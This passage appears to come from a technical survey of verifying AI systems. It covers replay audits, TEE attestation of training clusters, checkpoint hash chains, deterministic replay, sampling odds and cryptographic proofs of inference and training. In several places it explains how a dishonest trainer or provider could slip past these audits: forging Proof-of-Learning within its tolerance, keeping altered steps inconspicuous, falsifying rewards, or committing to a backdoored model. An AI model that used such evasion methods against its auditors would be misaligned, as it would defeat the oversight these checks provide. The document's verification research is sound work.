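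Replay also can't detect anything that leaves the answer unchanged. A server could send a copy of every prompt to a third party, return the right tokens and pass every replay audit. Checking for this would require a record of the server's network connections, or evidence that its software could not have sent the copies.

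## Can a distributed training run be attested or replayed?

A verifier can check a finished answer in one pass but not a training run, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Replaying a step takes about as much computation as running it did. Each step also runs on many machines, so a verifier who wants to know how a model was trained needs evidence from all of them.

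### What the evidence has to cover

Suppose 4,096 GPUs train a model together, eight to a machine. Launch-time attestation of this cluster requires 512 CPU reports and 4,096 GPU reports, and these describe only the separate machines. To describe the run, the operator also has to record which machines took part, which training examples each step used and in what order, and what the machines sent one another. In every step, each GPU uses its own share of the examples to compute gradients, which indicate how to change the weights. The GPUs then add their gradients together, so one false message can affect the whole model.

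Failures, restarts and changes to the code also interrupt long runs. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 48 H100s so that anyone could check the run. The run lasted 29.5 days, and engineering problems split it into seven segments. The batch size changed twice on schedule, and a rule for handling sudden jumps in the gradients skipped ten of the 80,957 steps. An auditor who replayed the run without knowing about the skipped steps would end up with different weights.

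### Attesting the cluster

C8s, the confidential-cluster design mentioned earlier, covers the machines and their membership in the cluster. It builds on Kubernetes, whose control plane assigns programs to machines. On a rented cluster, the cloud provider usually runs the control plane. C8s lets the control plane schedule work but does not trust it.

The operator first attests a certificate service by hand. The service then sends each new machine a nonce and verifies the machine's CPU and GPU evidence, including the firmware version and launch measurement. Each program on the machine then creates a key pair and receives a certificate for it, based on the machine's report and a hash of the program's container image. Programs accept connections only from certificate holders. The service makes 512 checks for 512 machines, whereas direct checks between machines would involve 130,816 pairs.

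A component inside the TEE also checks every container image against a signed list before starting it, so the control plane can't run a program that isn't on the list. C8s can instead give each program its own confidential virtual machine, but Asad and colleagues consider whole-machine TEEs attractive for single-customer training because they let programs share the GPUs.

Certificates last for hours, and renewing one requires fresh attestation, so a month-long run repeats the check many times. A machine that replaces a failed one must also pass it. These checks can interrupt training. If the operator raises the minimum firmware version to fix a security flaw, machines with older firmware leave the run when their certificates expire. If the certificate service fails, running programs can continue until their certificates expire, but replacement machines can't join.

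A certificate shows that a program belongs to the cluster, but not which examples it read or whether its gradients were correct. Asad and colleagues state that the image check does not cover runtime behaviour. The operator would also have to sign a list of each GPU's place in the job, because the order in which GPUs add their gradients affects the result.

### Traffic between GPUs

Within one machine, encrypting the NVLink connections between GPUs caused the 10–13% training slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured on eight B200s.

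Connecting several machines is harder. Many clusters let a network card read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. The encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU ran at only about 10 gigabytes a second. A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients. If eight GPUs each held an eighth of them, the gradients would take about 1.75 seconds to leave the GPUs, before crossing the network.

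Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across machines, so the full overhead is unknown. The *OPEN-1B* cluster also lacked direct network access to GPU memory, and an ordinary PyTorch version of the same job reached only 66% of its ideal speed on six machines. Rack-scale systems, which join dozens of GPUs by NVLink, could keep more traffic off the slow network path, but the B200 measurements cover at most eight GPUs. TDISP, a newer standard, would let a confidential virtual machine use a network card directly, but the hardware and drivers in the B200 tests did not yet support it.

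### A chain of checkpoints

A hash chain can connect evidence about the machines to evidence about the training. Suppose an operator divides a run of 100,000 steps into 1,000 segments of 100. It could build the chain as follows:

1. Hash the starting state, s₀, and publish the hash with a description of the job.
2. For each segment i, hash the code, pᵢ, and the settings, qᵢ, including the learning rate and the list of GPUs.
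3. Hash the batches of training data in the order the job uses them, giving dᵢ.
4. At the end of the segment, save the new state and hash it, giving sᵢ.
5. Compute the link cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₋₁, dᵢ, pᵢ, qᵢ, sᵢ), sign it, and send it to a log that the operator does not control.

If engineers change the code during the run, pᵢ changes at that link, and an auditor can ask for both versions. After a crash, the operator adds an entry naming the checkpoint the run resumed from, so the abandoned steps stay on record. When Gensyn restarted its run from a checkpoint, it compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the first attempt.

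The saved state has to include more than the weights. The usual training algorithm, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight, so two runs with identical weights but different averages will diverge at the next step. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the state of the random-number generator and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. Chantasantitam and colleagues' order-independent hash can show which records a program read, but a replay also needs the order in which it read them.

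These checkpoints take up a lot of space. Gensyn's model uses two bytes for each weight and eight more for that weight's two averages, or about 16 gigabytes per checkpoint. Saving one every 100 steps adds up to about 13 terabytes. At the same precision, a single checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take 10 terabytes.

A TEE can sign every link, but its signature and a replay establish different things:

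| Part of the link | What a TEE can sign | What a replay can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Previous state | The program loaded a checkpoint with this hash | The next segment starts from that checkpoint |
| Data | The program read these examples in this order | Training on them leads to the recorded result |
| Code and settings | The measured software loaded them | Running them leads to the recorded result |
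| Messages between GPUs | Attested programs held both ends of the connection | The gradients and their sum are right |
| New state | The program saved a checkpoint with this hash | The checkpoint follows from everything above |

The TEE's evidence covers the whole run with little overhead, but a bit flip or a hijacked kernel could still produce a wrong checkpoint with a valid signature. A replay would reveal the error without requiring trust in the operator's hardware, but only if it included the affected segment. Replay also can't show which machines took part. AFTUNE, another 2026 system that Xia and colleagues describe, combines a TEE with sampled replay.

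Neither kind of evidence shows that the training data was harmless. If the operator commits to poisoned examples and trains on them as recorded, every check will pass. A customer also has to compare the hash of the final weights with the model hash in the server's receipts, or the operator could train one model properly and serve another.

### When a replay only roughly matches

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced an early form of this record. The trainer saves the weights at intervals, together with the settings, a list of the data used and signatures of that data. The verifier loads one set of weights, repeats the training up to the next set and compares the results. Honest runs differ slightly, so the verifier accepts any result within a certain distance. In the notation of *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), the test is

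d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where θᵢ is a saved set of weights, xᵢ is the data, g is the training update, d is the distance and ε is the limit. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the limit should be larger than the differences between honest replays but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs.

This tolerance makes forgery possible. The distance reduces millions of weights to one number, so more than one checkpoint can pass, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes. Small deviations can also accumulate. If the limit is 0.01, a trainer could move the weights by 0.01 in a chosen direction in each of 1,000 segments, for a total of up to 10, and every segment would still pass. To save work, verifiers concentrated on the segments with the largest weight changes, so a dishonest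 trainer could try to avoid scrutiny by keeping the weight changes small in the segments it altered.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several studies that forged Proof-of-Learning evidence. It also discusses Proof-of-Training-Data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023. Its verifier tests whether each checkpoint performs unusually well on the examples it was supposedly just trained on, since models tend to memorise recent examples temporarily. The method withstands several known attacks on Proof-of-Learning, but models do not always memorise in this way. Donaghy and colleagues warn that it could also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, because a few examples can be enough to plant one.

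### Making the replay exact

The later systems remove the tolerance by making honest runs match bit for bit. Srivastava and colleagues do this across different GPU types by training in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding each layer's output to 32 bits. Rounding usually removes the differences between GPUs, but it can fail when a value is near the boundary between rounding down and rounding up. If the system rounded to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on the trainer's GPU would become 2, while 2.5001 on the auditor's would become 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those decisions where its own value is also near the boundary.

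This gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU for ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and GPT-2 (117 million). The compressed log for ResNet-50 took 96 megabytes per step, or 7.5 terabytes over the full run of about 78,000 steps, although the auditor needed only about 25 corrections per step. A dishonest trainer could steer the result by choosing its rounding directions, but only among models that differ in those few decisions.

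*Verde* avoids rounding logs by using RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every GPU. RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic on one GPU at a time. On an A100, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer than with PyTorch, and the overhead on an older T4 was 374%.

Gensyn extended RepOps to a whole cluster for the *OPEN-1B* run. The training data forms one numbered sequence of text windows, and window m goes to GPU m mod R, where R is the number of GPUs. Window 13 goes to GPU 1 when there are four GPUs and to GPU 5 when there are eight. Each window belongs to the same training step however many GPUs there are. Random numbers depend only on the seed and a position, so they do not change with the hardware.

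The GPUs also add their gradients in a fixed order. The eight GPUs in a machine add theirs in numerical order, and the six machines, A to F, then combine their totals as ((A + B) + (C + D)) + (E + F). To replay a step, an auditor's computer does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another and adds the results in the same order. This works on NVIDIA GPUs, CPUs and Apple chips. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes the other processors do the same.

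Exactness made training on six machines 5.2 times slower than an ordinary PyTorch version. Hashing the full state at every step added about six seconds per step and brought the slowdown to 6.7 times. RepOps is proprietary, and a bug in it could produce the same wrong bits in both the training run and the audit.

Xia and colleagues accept a narrower guarantee in exchange for speed. Their method requires the auditor to have the same type of GPU and software as the trainer, and it covers LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. All 2,100 steps they replayed on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters matched exactly. Deterministic kernels caused nearly all the slowdown, while hashing and saving checkpoints added less than 1% because LoRA has little state to save.

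| System | Training tested | Replay hardware | Time compared with ordinary training | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-50 and GPT-2 | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2–1.4 times | 96 MB and 20 MB of logs per step |
| *Verde*, 2025 | Llama, 1 billion parameters | NVIDIA GPUs, one at a time | 1.67 times on an A100 | Depends on the number of checkpoints |
| Donaghy and colleagues, 2026 | 1.61 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | NVIDIA GPUs, CPUs, Apple chips | 6.7 times, including hashing | About 13 TB of checkpoints |
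| Xia and colleagues, 2026 | LoRA, 7 billion parameters | Same GPU type and software | 1.13–1.50 times | LoRA state every five steps |

The last approach already looks affordable for a company fine-tuning a model on rented GPUs, but a frontier developer is unlikely to accept a sixfold slowdown. Xia and colleagues describe another system, Hawkeye (2026), that reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. If researchers can extend this to whole training steps, auditors might be able to replay runs that used fast standard kernels.

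### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Suppose a trainer and an auditor both run the same job of 1,024 segments and get different weights. They agree on the starting state, so a judge can use binary search to find where they diverged. The judge first compares their checkpoint hashes after segment 512, then searches the second half if the hashes match or the first half if they differ. After ten comparisons, one segment remains, which both parties started from the same state but finished in different states. Srivastava and colleagues arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs into a single root hash, so neither party can change an earlier checkpoint during the dispute.

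*Verde* replaces the binary search with fewer, larger rounds. In a job of 8,000 steps, each trainer might save 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. A referee finds the first checkpoint at which the trainers differ, and they rerun the 400 steps leading up to it, recording a hash every 20 steps. They then rerun the disputed 20 steps and hash each one. In total, they repeat 420 steps, or 5.25% of the job. For a model with eight billion 32-bit weights, the 20 checkpoints take up 640 gigabytes, or three times that if they include AdamW's running averages.

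The trainers then rerun the disputed step and hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, including those that calculate gradients and update the weights. The referee finds the first operation on which the trainers differ. If they used different operations, the referee checks which one the customer's model specifies. If their inputs differ, the referee traces them back to the agreed checkpoint, the training data or an earlier operation. If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

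This identifies the wrong result as long as one trainer is honest. Two trainers who collude can return the same false weights, and then there is no dispute to resolve.

### How many segments to replay

Running a large job twice is expensive, so an auditor may replay only a sample. If the auditor picks n of N segments at random and k of them are bad, the chance of picking at least one bad segment is

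1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 10 of 1,000 segments, the results are:

| Altered segments | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 65% |

If one of a run's 1,000 segments has been altered, the auditor must replay 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling works well against a provider that cheats on many answers, but one altered training segment may be enough to plant a backdoor. Later segments replay without any mismatch because they start from the altered weights and the training from there is correct.

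Xia and colleagues try to improve the odds by sampling more heavily where the recorded loss (the model's error) or the size of the weight update looks unusual. In one test, the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate in five of 100 steps. For a 90% chance of checking at least one of those five, an auditor needed to sample 12 steps instead of the 37 needed with random sampling, which cut the audit time by 49%. When the trainer had skipped five updates instead, the method favored the wrong steps, so the auditor needed 46 and the audit took 38% longer than with random sampling. These sample sizes were chosen using knowledge of which steps were bad, which a real auditor would not have.

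The trainer writes the records that guide this sampling and could make its altered steps look ordinary, so it has to commit to every record before the auditor draws the sample. In another test, the auditor drew ten of 100 steps and caught a false report at step 35, where the trainer had recorded an update of size zero. By then the auditor had replayed 34 steps, because checking one step meant starting from an earlier checkpoint. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

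Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing the replay among many volunteers. A single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and 2.4 years to replay the whole run, assuming the speed per GPU that Gensyn measured on one eight-GPU machine with hashing turned off. The checkpoints divide the run into about 810 segments. If volunteers each picked a segment at random, they would need about 5,900 replays on average to cover them all, compared with about 810 if segments were assigned. Volunteers can replay the run because Gensyn published the data and checkpoints. A developer that keeps them secret would have to give auditors private access.

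### Why reinforcement learning is harder

Pretraining data exists before the run starts, so an auditor can reconstruct every batch. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its training data during the run. Each time the model attempts a problem, called a rollout, a scoring program or a person gives the attempt a reward. The trainer then changes the weights to make highly rewarded attempts more likely.

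To keep the GPUs busy, one group of machines may generate rollouts while another updates the weights. When the trainer reaches version 12 of the weights, its next batch might include one rollout from version 10 and another that started under version 11 and finished under version 12. If the trainer takes whichever rollouts finish first, a slow network connection can change the batch and therefore all the later weights. A replay can't recreate that delay, so the log has to record the order in which rollouts arrived and which version of the weights generated each token, as well as the random seed and sampling settings.

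If the model uses outside tools during training, the record must also include the results it received from them, because an auditor needs those results to replay the run, just as when replaying a single answer. Even rerunning code that the model wrote may not reproduce them, since a program that barely finished within its time limit may exceed it on a second run.

With a complete log, the auditor can treat the rollouts and rewards as fixed data and replay the weight update exactly. The text takes little space, since a batch of 8,192 rollouts of 4,000 tokens each needs about 131 megabytes at four bytes per token. The auditor can then check in a single pass whether the model could have produced each rollout, much as *INTELLECT-2* did for answers from strangers' computers. The check requires the version of the weights that generated the rollout, which the operator must have saved or the auditor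 must recreate.

The rewards and the selection of rollouts are easier to falsify. If the operator changes a reward from 0 to 1 in the log, the update will still replay from the false value. Rerunning the scorer would catch this if the scorer is a fixed program, but not if a person gave the reward. The operator could also discard unwelcome rollouts and claim that they arrived too late. A TEE would help more than replay here. An attested queue could sign each rollout as it arrived, and an attested gateway could sign each tool's response, although neither could show that a web page was accurate or that a human rater was honest.

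## Can cryptographic proofs do the job instead?

A proof of inference is data that shows that an answer follows from a particular set of weights and input. Replay can show the same thing, but only to someone who has the weights. A signed receipt can show it to anyone, but is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signed it. A proof avoids both problems, but even the fastest provers of late 2026 need tens of times as much computation as computing the answer does.

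Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives an exact version of what such a proof establishes. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights W, a short value that fixes them. The proof then shows that

y = F(W, x, r),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is a random seed derived partly from the customer's nonce, and F is a published function that covers the whole model. In Sable, F includes the sampler and the rule for when to stop, so a provider can't cut an answer short.

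The equation doesn't mention a machine, and that makes a proof very different from attestation:

| Event | Attested receipt | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit in the GPU changes the answer | Still passes | The provider can't produce a valid proof |
| An attacker steals a TEE's signing key | The attacker can forge receipts | No effect |
| The server runs an unapproved kernel that gives the right result | Fails if the measurements cover the kernel | Passes |
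| The server sends a copy of the prompt to a third party | Fails if this required unapproved software | Passes |

### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and checking a product is much cheaper than computing it. The simplest method is Freivalds' check. Suppose a server multiplies A by B and returns C:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
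    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
```

The last entry of C should be 50. To find out whether C = AB, the verifier picks a random vector r, say (3, 5), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

Br = (5×3 + 6×5, 7×3 + 8×5) = (45, 61)

A(Br) = (1×45 + 2×61, 3×45 + 4×61) = (167, 379)

Cr = (19×3 + 22×5, 43×3 + 51×5) = (167, 384)

The second entries differ, so C is wrong. The check would have missed this error only if the second entry of r had been 0.

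In practice, the verifier works in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime q. If C is wrong, at least one row of AB − C has a nonzero entry. For any choice of the other entries of r, only one of the q possible values for the matching entry makes that row's product with r equal zero. So the check misses a wrong C with probability at most 1/q, and k independent vectors reduce this to 1/qᵏ. With a 31-bit prime, one vector misses an error about once in two billion tries, if the server fixed C before it learned r.

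For n × n matrices, the check takes about 3n² multiplications, while ordinary matrix multiplication takes n³. At n = 5,120, the width of the model Qwen2.5-32B, the check takes 79 million multiplications instead of 134 billion.

This advantage disappears when a server generates one token at a time for one customer. Each product is then a matrix times a single vector, and Freivalds' check takes as much computation as redoing the multiplication. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by encoding each weight matrix in advance with an error-correcting code. The code spreads even a single wrong entry over many positions, so the customer can catch the error by checking a few positions at random.

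In this system, the server computes the matrix products, and the customer's computer checks them and does the rest of the computation, including attention. A laptop without a separate GPU generated 7–15 checked tokens per second from a Llama 4 model with 400 billion parameters, and the server did almost no extra work. But this method requires public weights, a fast connection, and a customer willing to do part of the computation.

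### Proving the whole model

A full proof system starts by converting the model to integers, because every operation needs a single correct result. Sable stores weights and the inputs to matrix products as integers from −127 to 127, and its function F specifies every rounding. The proof works modulo a prime p slightly below 2³¹, so values wrap around at p, just as 102 becomes 1 modulo 101. A dishonest prover could exploit this if a value could grow past p. Sable therefore keeps every value within proven limits. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of these integers stays below 2²⁹.

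For matrix products, many systems use the sum-check protocol, which lets the verifier check a product without seeing the matrices. Take A and B from the earlier example, with the correct C. The verifier picks two random numbers, say u = 3 and v = 5. It combines rows with the weights 1 − u and u, or −2 and 3, and columns with the weights 1 − v and v, or −4 and 5. Applied to the rows of A, this gives (7, 8). Applied to the columns of B, it gives (10, 12). Applied to both the rows and columns of C, it gives 166. If C = AB, then

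7×10 + 8×12 = 166.

The sum here has two terms, but in a real model it has thousands, and sum-check shortens it. The prover draws a straight line through the two values from A, which is 7 + t, and another through the two from B, which is 10 + 2t. At t = 0 and t = 1, these lines give the original values. The prover sends their product:

g(t) = (7 + t)(10 + 2t) = 70 + 24t + 2t².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166. It then picks a random t, say 4, and computes g(4) = 198. Since 11 × 18 = 198, the verifier still needs to check that the lines have the values 11 and 18 at t = 4. The prover shows this by opening its commitments to the two matrices at that point.

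A prover with a false total would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. A check at a random t from a field of q elements therefore misses the difference with probability at most 2/q. Sable draws each t from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 8,192 products takes 13 rounds.

Functions such as SiLU would be expensive to prove with arithmetic alone, so the developer publishes a table of all valid input-output pairs. A lookup argument shows that every pair the prover used is in the table. Suppose the verifier's random numbers compress the table's three pairs to 3, 5 and 7, and the prover used the first pair twice and the last once. Then, for any Z,

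1/(Z−3) + 1/(Z−3) + 1/(Z−7) = 2/(Z−3) + 0/(Z−5) + 1/(Z−7).

The left side lists the prover's lookups, and the right side counts how often each table entry occurs. A false pair that compressed to 4 would add 1/(Z−4) to the left, and no term on the right could cancel it. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z. Modulo p, however, p copies of a false pair would add up to zero. A proof covering 16,384 tokens contains about 700 billion lookups, far more than p, so Sable checks them in groups small enough to rule this out.

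The weight commitment ties all these checks to one model. In Sable, the prover encodes the weights with an error-correcting code and hashes the result into Merkle trees. A hash of all the messages so far replaces the verifier's random choices, so the prover can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

### What a proof of inference costs

zkLLM, from 2024, was an early system for large language models. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, it took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself would take about a third of a second on the same GPU at half its peak speed, so the proof took over 2,000 times as long.

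Some of its successors proved much smaller models on ordinary CPUs. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took 22 seconds per inference for models the size of GPT-2. DeepProve (2026) proves whole generated answers at 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a Gemma model with 270 million parameters.

*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which Anthropic researchers built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

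| System and model | Hardware | Proving speed | Time to check | Proof size | Multiple of ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13 billion parameters | A100 | 2,048 tokens in 803 s | Not given | Under 200 kB | Over 2,000 (estimate) |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 s | 19 s | 135 MiB | 50 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 tokens in 398 s | 40 s | 346 MiB | 41 |
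| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | About 110 tokens per second | 17–21 s | 19 MB | 72–94 |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 53 tokens per second | Not given | 4.4–7.9 MiB | Not given |

The multiples for Sable are relative to inference on Solberg's own integer server. The shorter Sable proof takes about 90 times as long as inference on a fast 8-bit server, which is close to FlashProve's figure.

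FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second mostly counts tokens that the model read rather than wrote. Solberg points out that, by default, each proof covers only one generated token, the most likely one after a 1,024-token window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and a truncated answer passes as a complete, shorter one. It reaches its speed by proving 24 windows together, which takes almost four minutes. A single window takes 58.8 seconds, according to Merbaum and colleagues.

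Both systems need a lot of memory. Sable used 37 GiB on the GPU and 101 GiB on the host for 4,096 tokens. FlashProve needs an 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of host memory, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

Much of this overhead comes from intermediate results. The 4,096-token Sable proof commits to 117 billion numbers, of which only 34 billion are weights. Xia and colleagues explain that GPU provers also rely mainly on integer arithmetic and leave most of the hardware built for AI unused. By comparison, Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations with PAL\*M. They decided against proofs because they considered them neither efficient nor versatile enough.

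Proofs are least attractive for open models, because a verifier can get the weights and rerun the computation. Solberg's server can redo the 4,096-token computation in 1.9 seconds, while the proof took 92.5 seconds to make, so a verifier with a similar GPU gains little from it. The proof is more useful to someone who has only a CPU or who needs evidence that other people can check later.

### The proved model and the deployed model

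Most commercial servers use floating-point arithmetic, but Sable and FlashProve prove the computation of an integer version of the model, whose predictions often differ. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had a different most likely token from the 16-bit original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text.

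Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on school mathematics problems. But a provider can't answer with the floating-point model and attach a proof about the integer one. At Sable's rate of disagreement, a 300-token answer from the floating-point model would contain about 41 tokens that the integer model would not have chosen.

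A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model itself. Solberg's server takes 1.86 seconds for a 4,096-token request, compared with about 1.1 seconds for a fast 8-bit server. Better engineering might close this gap, but customers would still have to accept the integer model's answers. The integer function is also undefined for inputs that push a value out of range, so the provider can't produce a proof for them.

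The alternative is to prove what an ordinary server did. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) attempts this for unmodified 16-bit and 8-bit servers, including random sampling. Calibration on five models produced no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. However, one proof for a Qwen3 model with just 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) extends interactive proofs, which include sum-check, to approximate arithmetic. Any proof that tolerates rounding differences gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat, as approximate replay does.

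### What zero knowledge hides

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that its statement is true. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, so the provider of a closed model could use them without exposing the weights. Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes, and the provider can use it for roughly 16 million requests before having to make a new one.

Sable does not have this property. Each proof reveals some encoded weights at random positions, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover the entire model. The current version is therefore suitable only for open models.

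A zero-knowledge proof does not hide the model's answer, and the verifier usually learns the model's general structure because the proof has to refer to it. Song's system hides prompts that the provider adds, but reveals the rough dimensions of some models. With Sable, the customer has to see the whole input, including the system prompt.

Hiding the weights also makes the commitment harder to interpret. Anyone can recompute the commitment to an open model from its published files. For a closed model, the commitment shows only that the provider used the same weights each time. An independent evaluator could test the model behind a given commitment, and customers could then check that their own answers came from that model. But if the provider committed to a model with a backdoor, every proof would still be valid.

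Customers also have to trust the program that checks the proofs. FlashProve includes a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in the proof language Lean. Lean guarantees that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by the security theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly. The prover needs less scrutiny because a bug in it can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, though it could make a proof fail or leak the weights.

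### Proofs of training

A proof of training has to cover the backward pass and the weight update as well as the forward pass. If a proof covered the whole run, the verifier would need only commitments to the starting weights, the data and the result, with no evidence about the thousands of machines involved or the messages between them.

Proofs of training require so much computation that they are much further from practical than proofs of inference. Duddu and colleagues chose TEEs for Laminator partly because, in earlier work, training a simple logistic regression model and proving the result took 72 seconds for one pass through the data. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system that handles deep neural networks, in 2024. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images, each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. Kaizen combines the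 proofs as it goes, so the final proof stays the same size however long the run lasts.

More recent systems prove LoRA fine-tuning of much larger models. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA took 122–249 seconds to prove each training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as running the step. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving one step required 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handled one layer at a time. Another system, VFT, took 17–31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and can fold the steps into one certificate.

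Proving that a frontier model was trained from scratch is far from practical. If proving takes 1,000 times as much computation as training, proving a one-month run would occupy the same cluster for 83 years. Full training also changes all the weights at every step, so the prover must commit to them repeatedly, whereas LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and the prover commits to them only once. If committing to a 400-billion-parameter model takes 39 minutes, as it did for FlashProve, 100,000 steps would require more than seven years of commitments on the same hardware.

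Proving something about the finished model takes less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed training objective on inputs chosen by an auditor. The time required doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, *zkLLMPoT* calculates a total of 131 seconds by adding up timings of individual operations. But the proof doesn't show which data or training steps produced the model, so it would not reveal that a developer had used forbidden data.

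Proofs of training can keep the data and weights private, but not the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this procedure, often a trade secret, is in effect part of the public proof or of the program that checks it.

### Proving only part of the work

A provider could commit to all its answers and prove only those that an auditor later selects, as in *IMMACULATE*. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as inference and the auditor selects one answer in 1,000, total computation rises by about 5%. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Solberg assumes, a Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. At that price, 300 audits would cost about $19 and give a 95% chance of catching a provider that alters 1% of its answers.

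The provider could also prove only some layers. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that produces a separate proof for each layer. The provider would have to commit to the values passed between layers before learning which layers it had to prove, so that it couldn't tailor the values to those layers. If it had rounded every layer to fewer bits, a proof of any layer would reveal the change. If it had altered just one of 64 layers, a random sample of eight would include that layer only 12.5% of the time. *NanoZK* estimates that proving all 12 layers of GPT-2 would take about two minutes, but this figure is projected from CPU tests of smaller layers and assumes 12 GPU provers working in parallel.

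Once the two parties in a dispute have narrowed their disagreement to one matrix multiplication, the provider could give a cryptographic proof of that operation instead of having a referee repeat it. The referee would then not need to see the weights, although the challenger would still need them to find the disagreement.

Proof techniques can also reduce how much hardware a customer has to trust. Merbaum and colleagues tested a system in which a trusted GPU, such as one inside a TEE, sends disguised matrix products to an untrusted GPU and checks the results. With Qwen2.5-72B, the trusted GPU took 19–27 milliseconds per generated token, excluding the time to prepare random masks in advance. The customer would still have to trust the TEE, but not the GPU that did most of the arithmetic.
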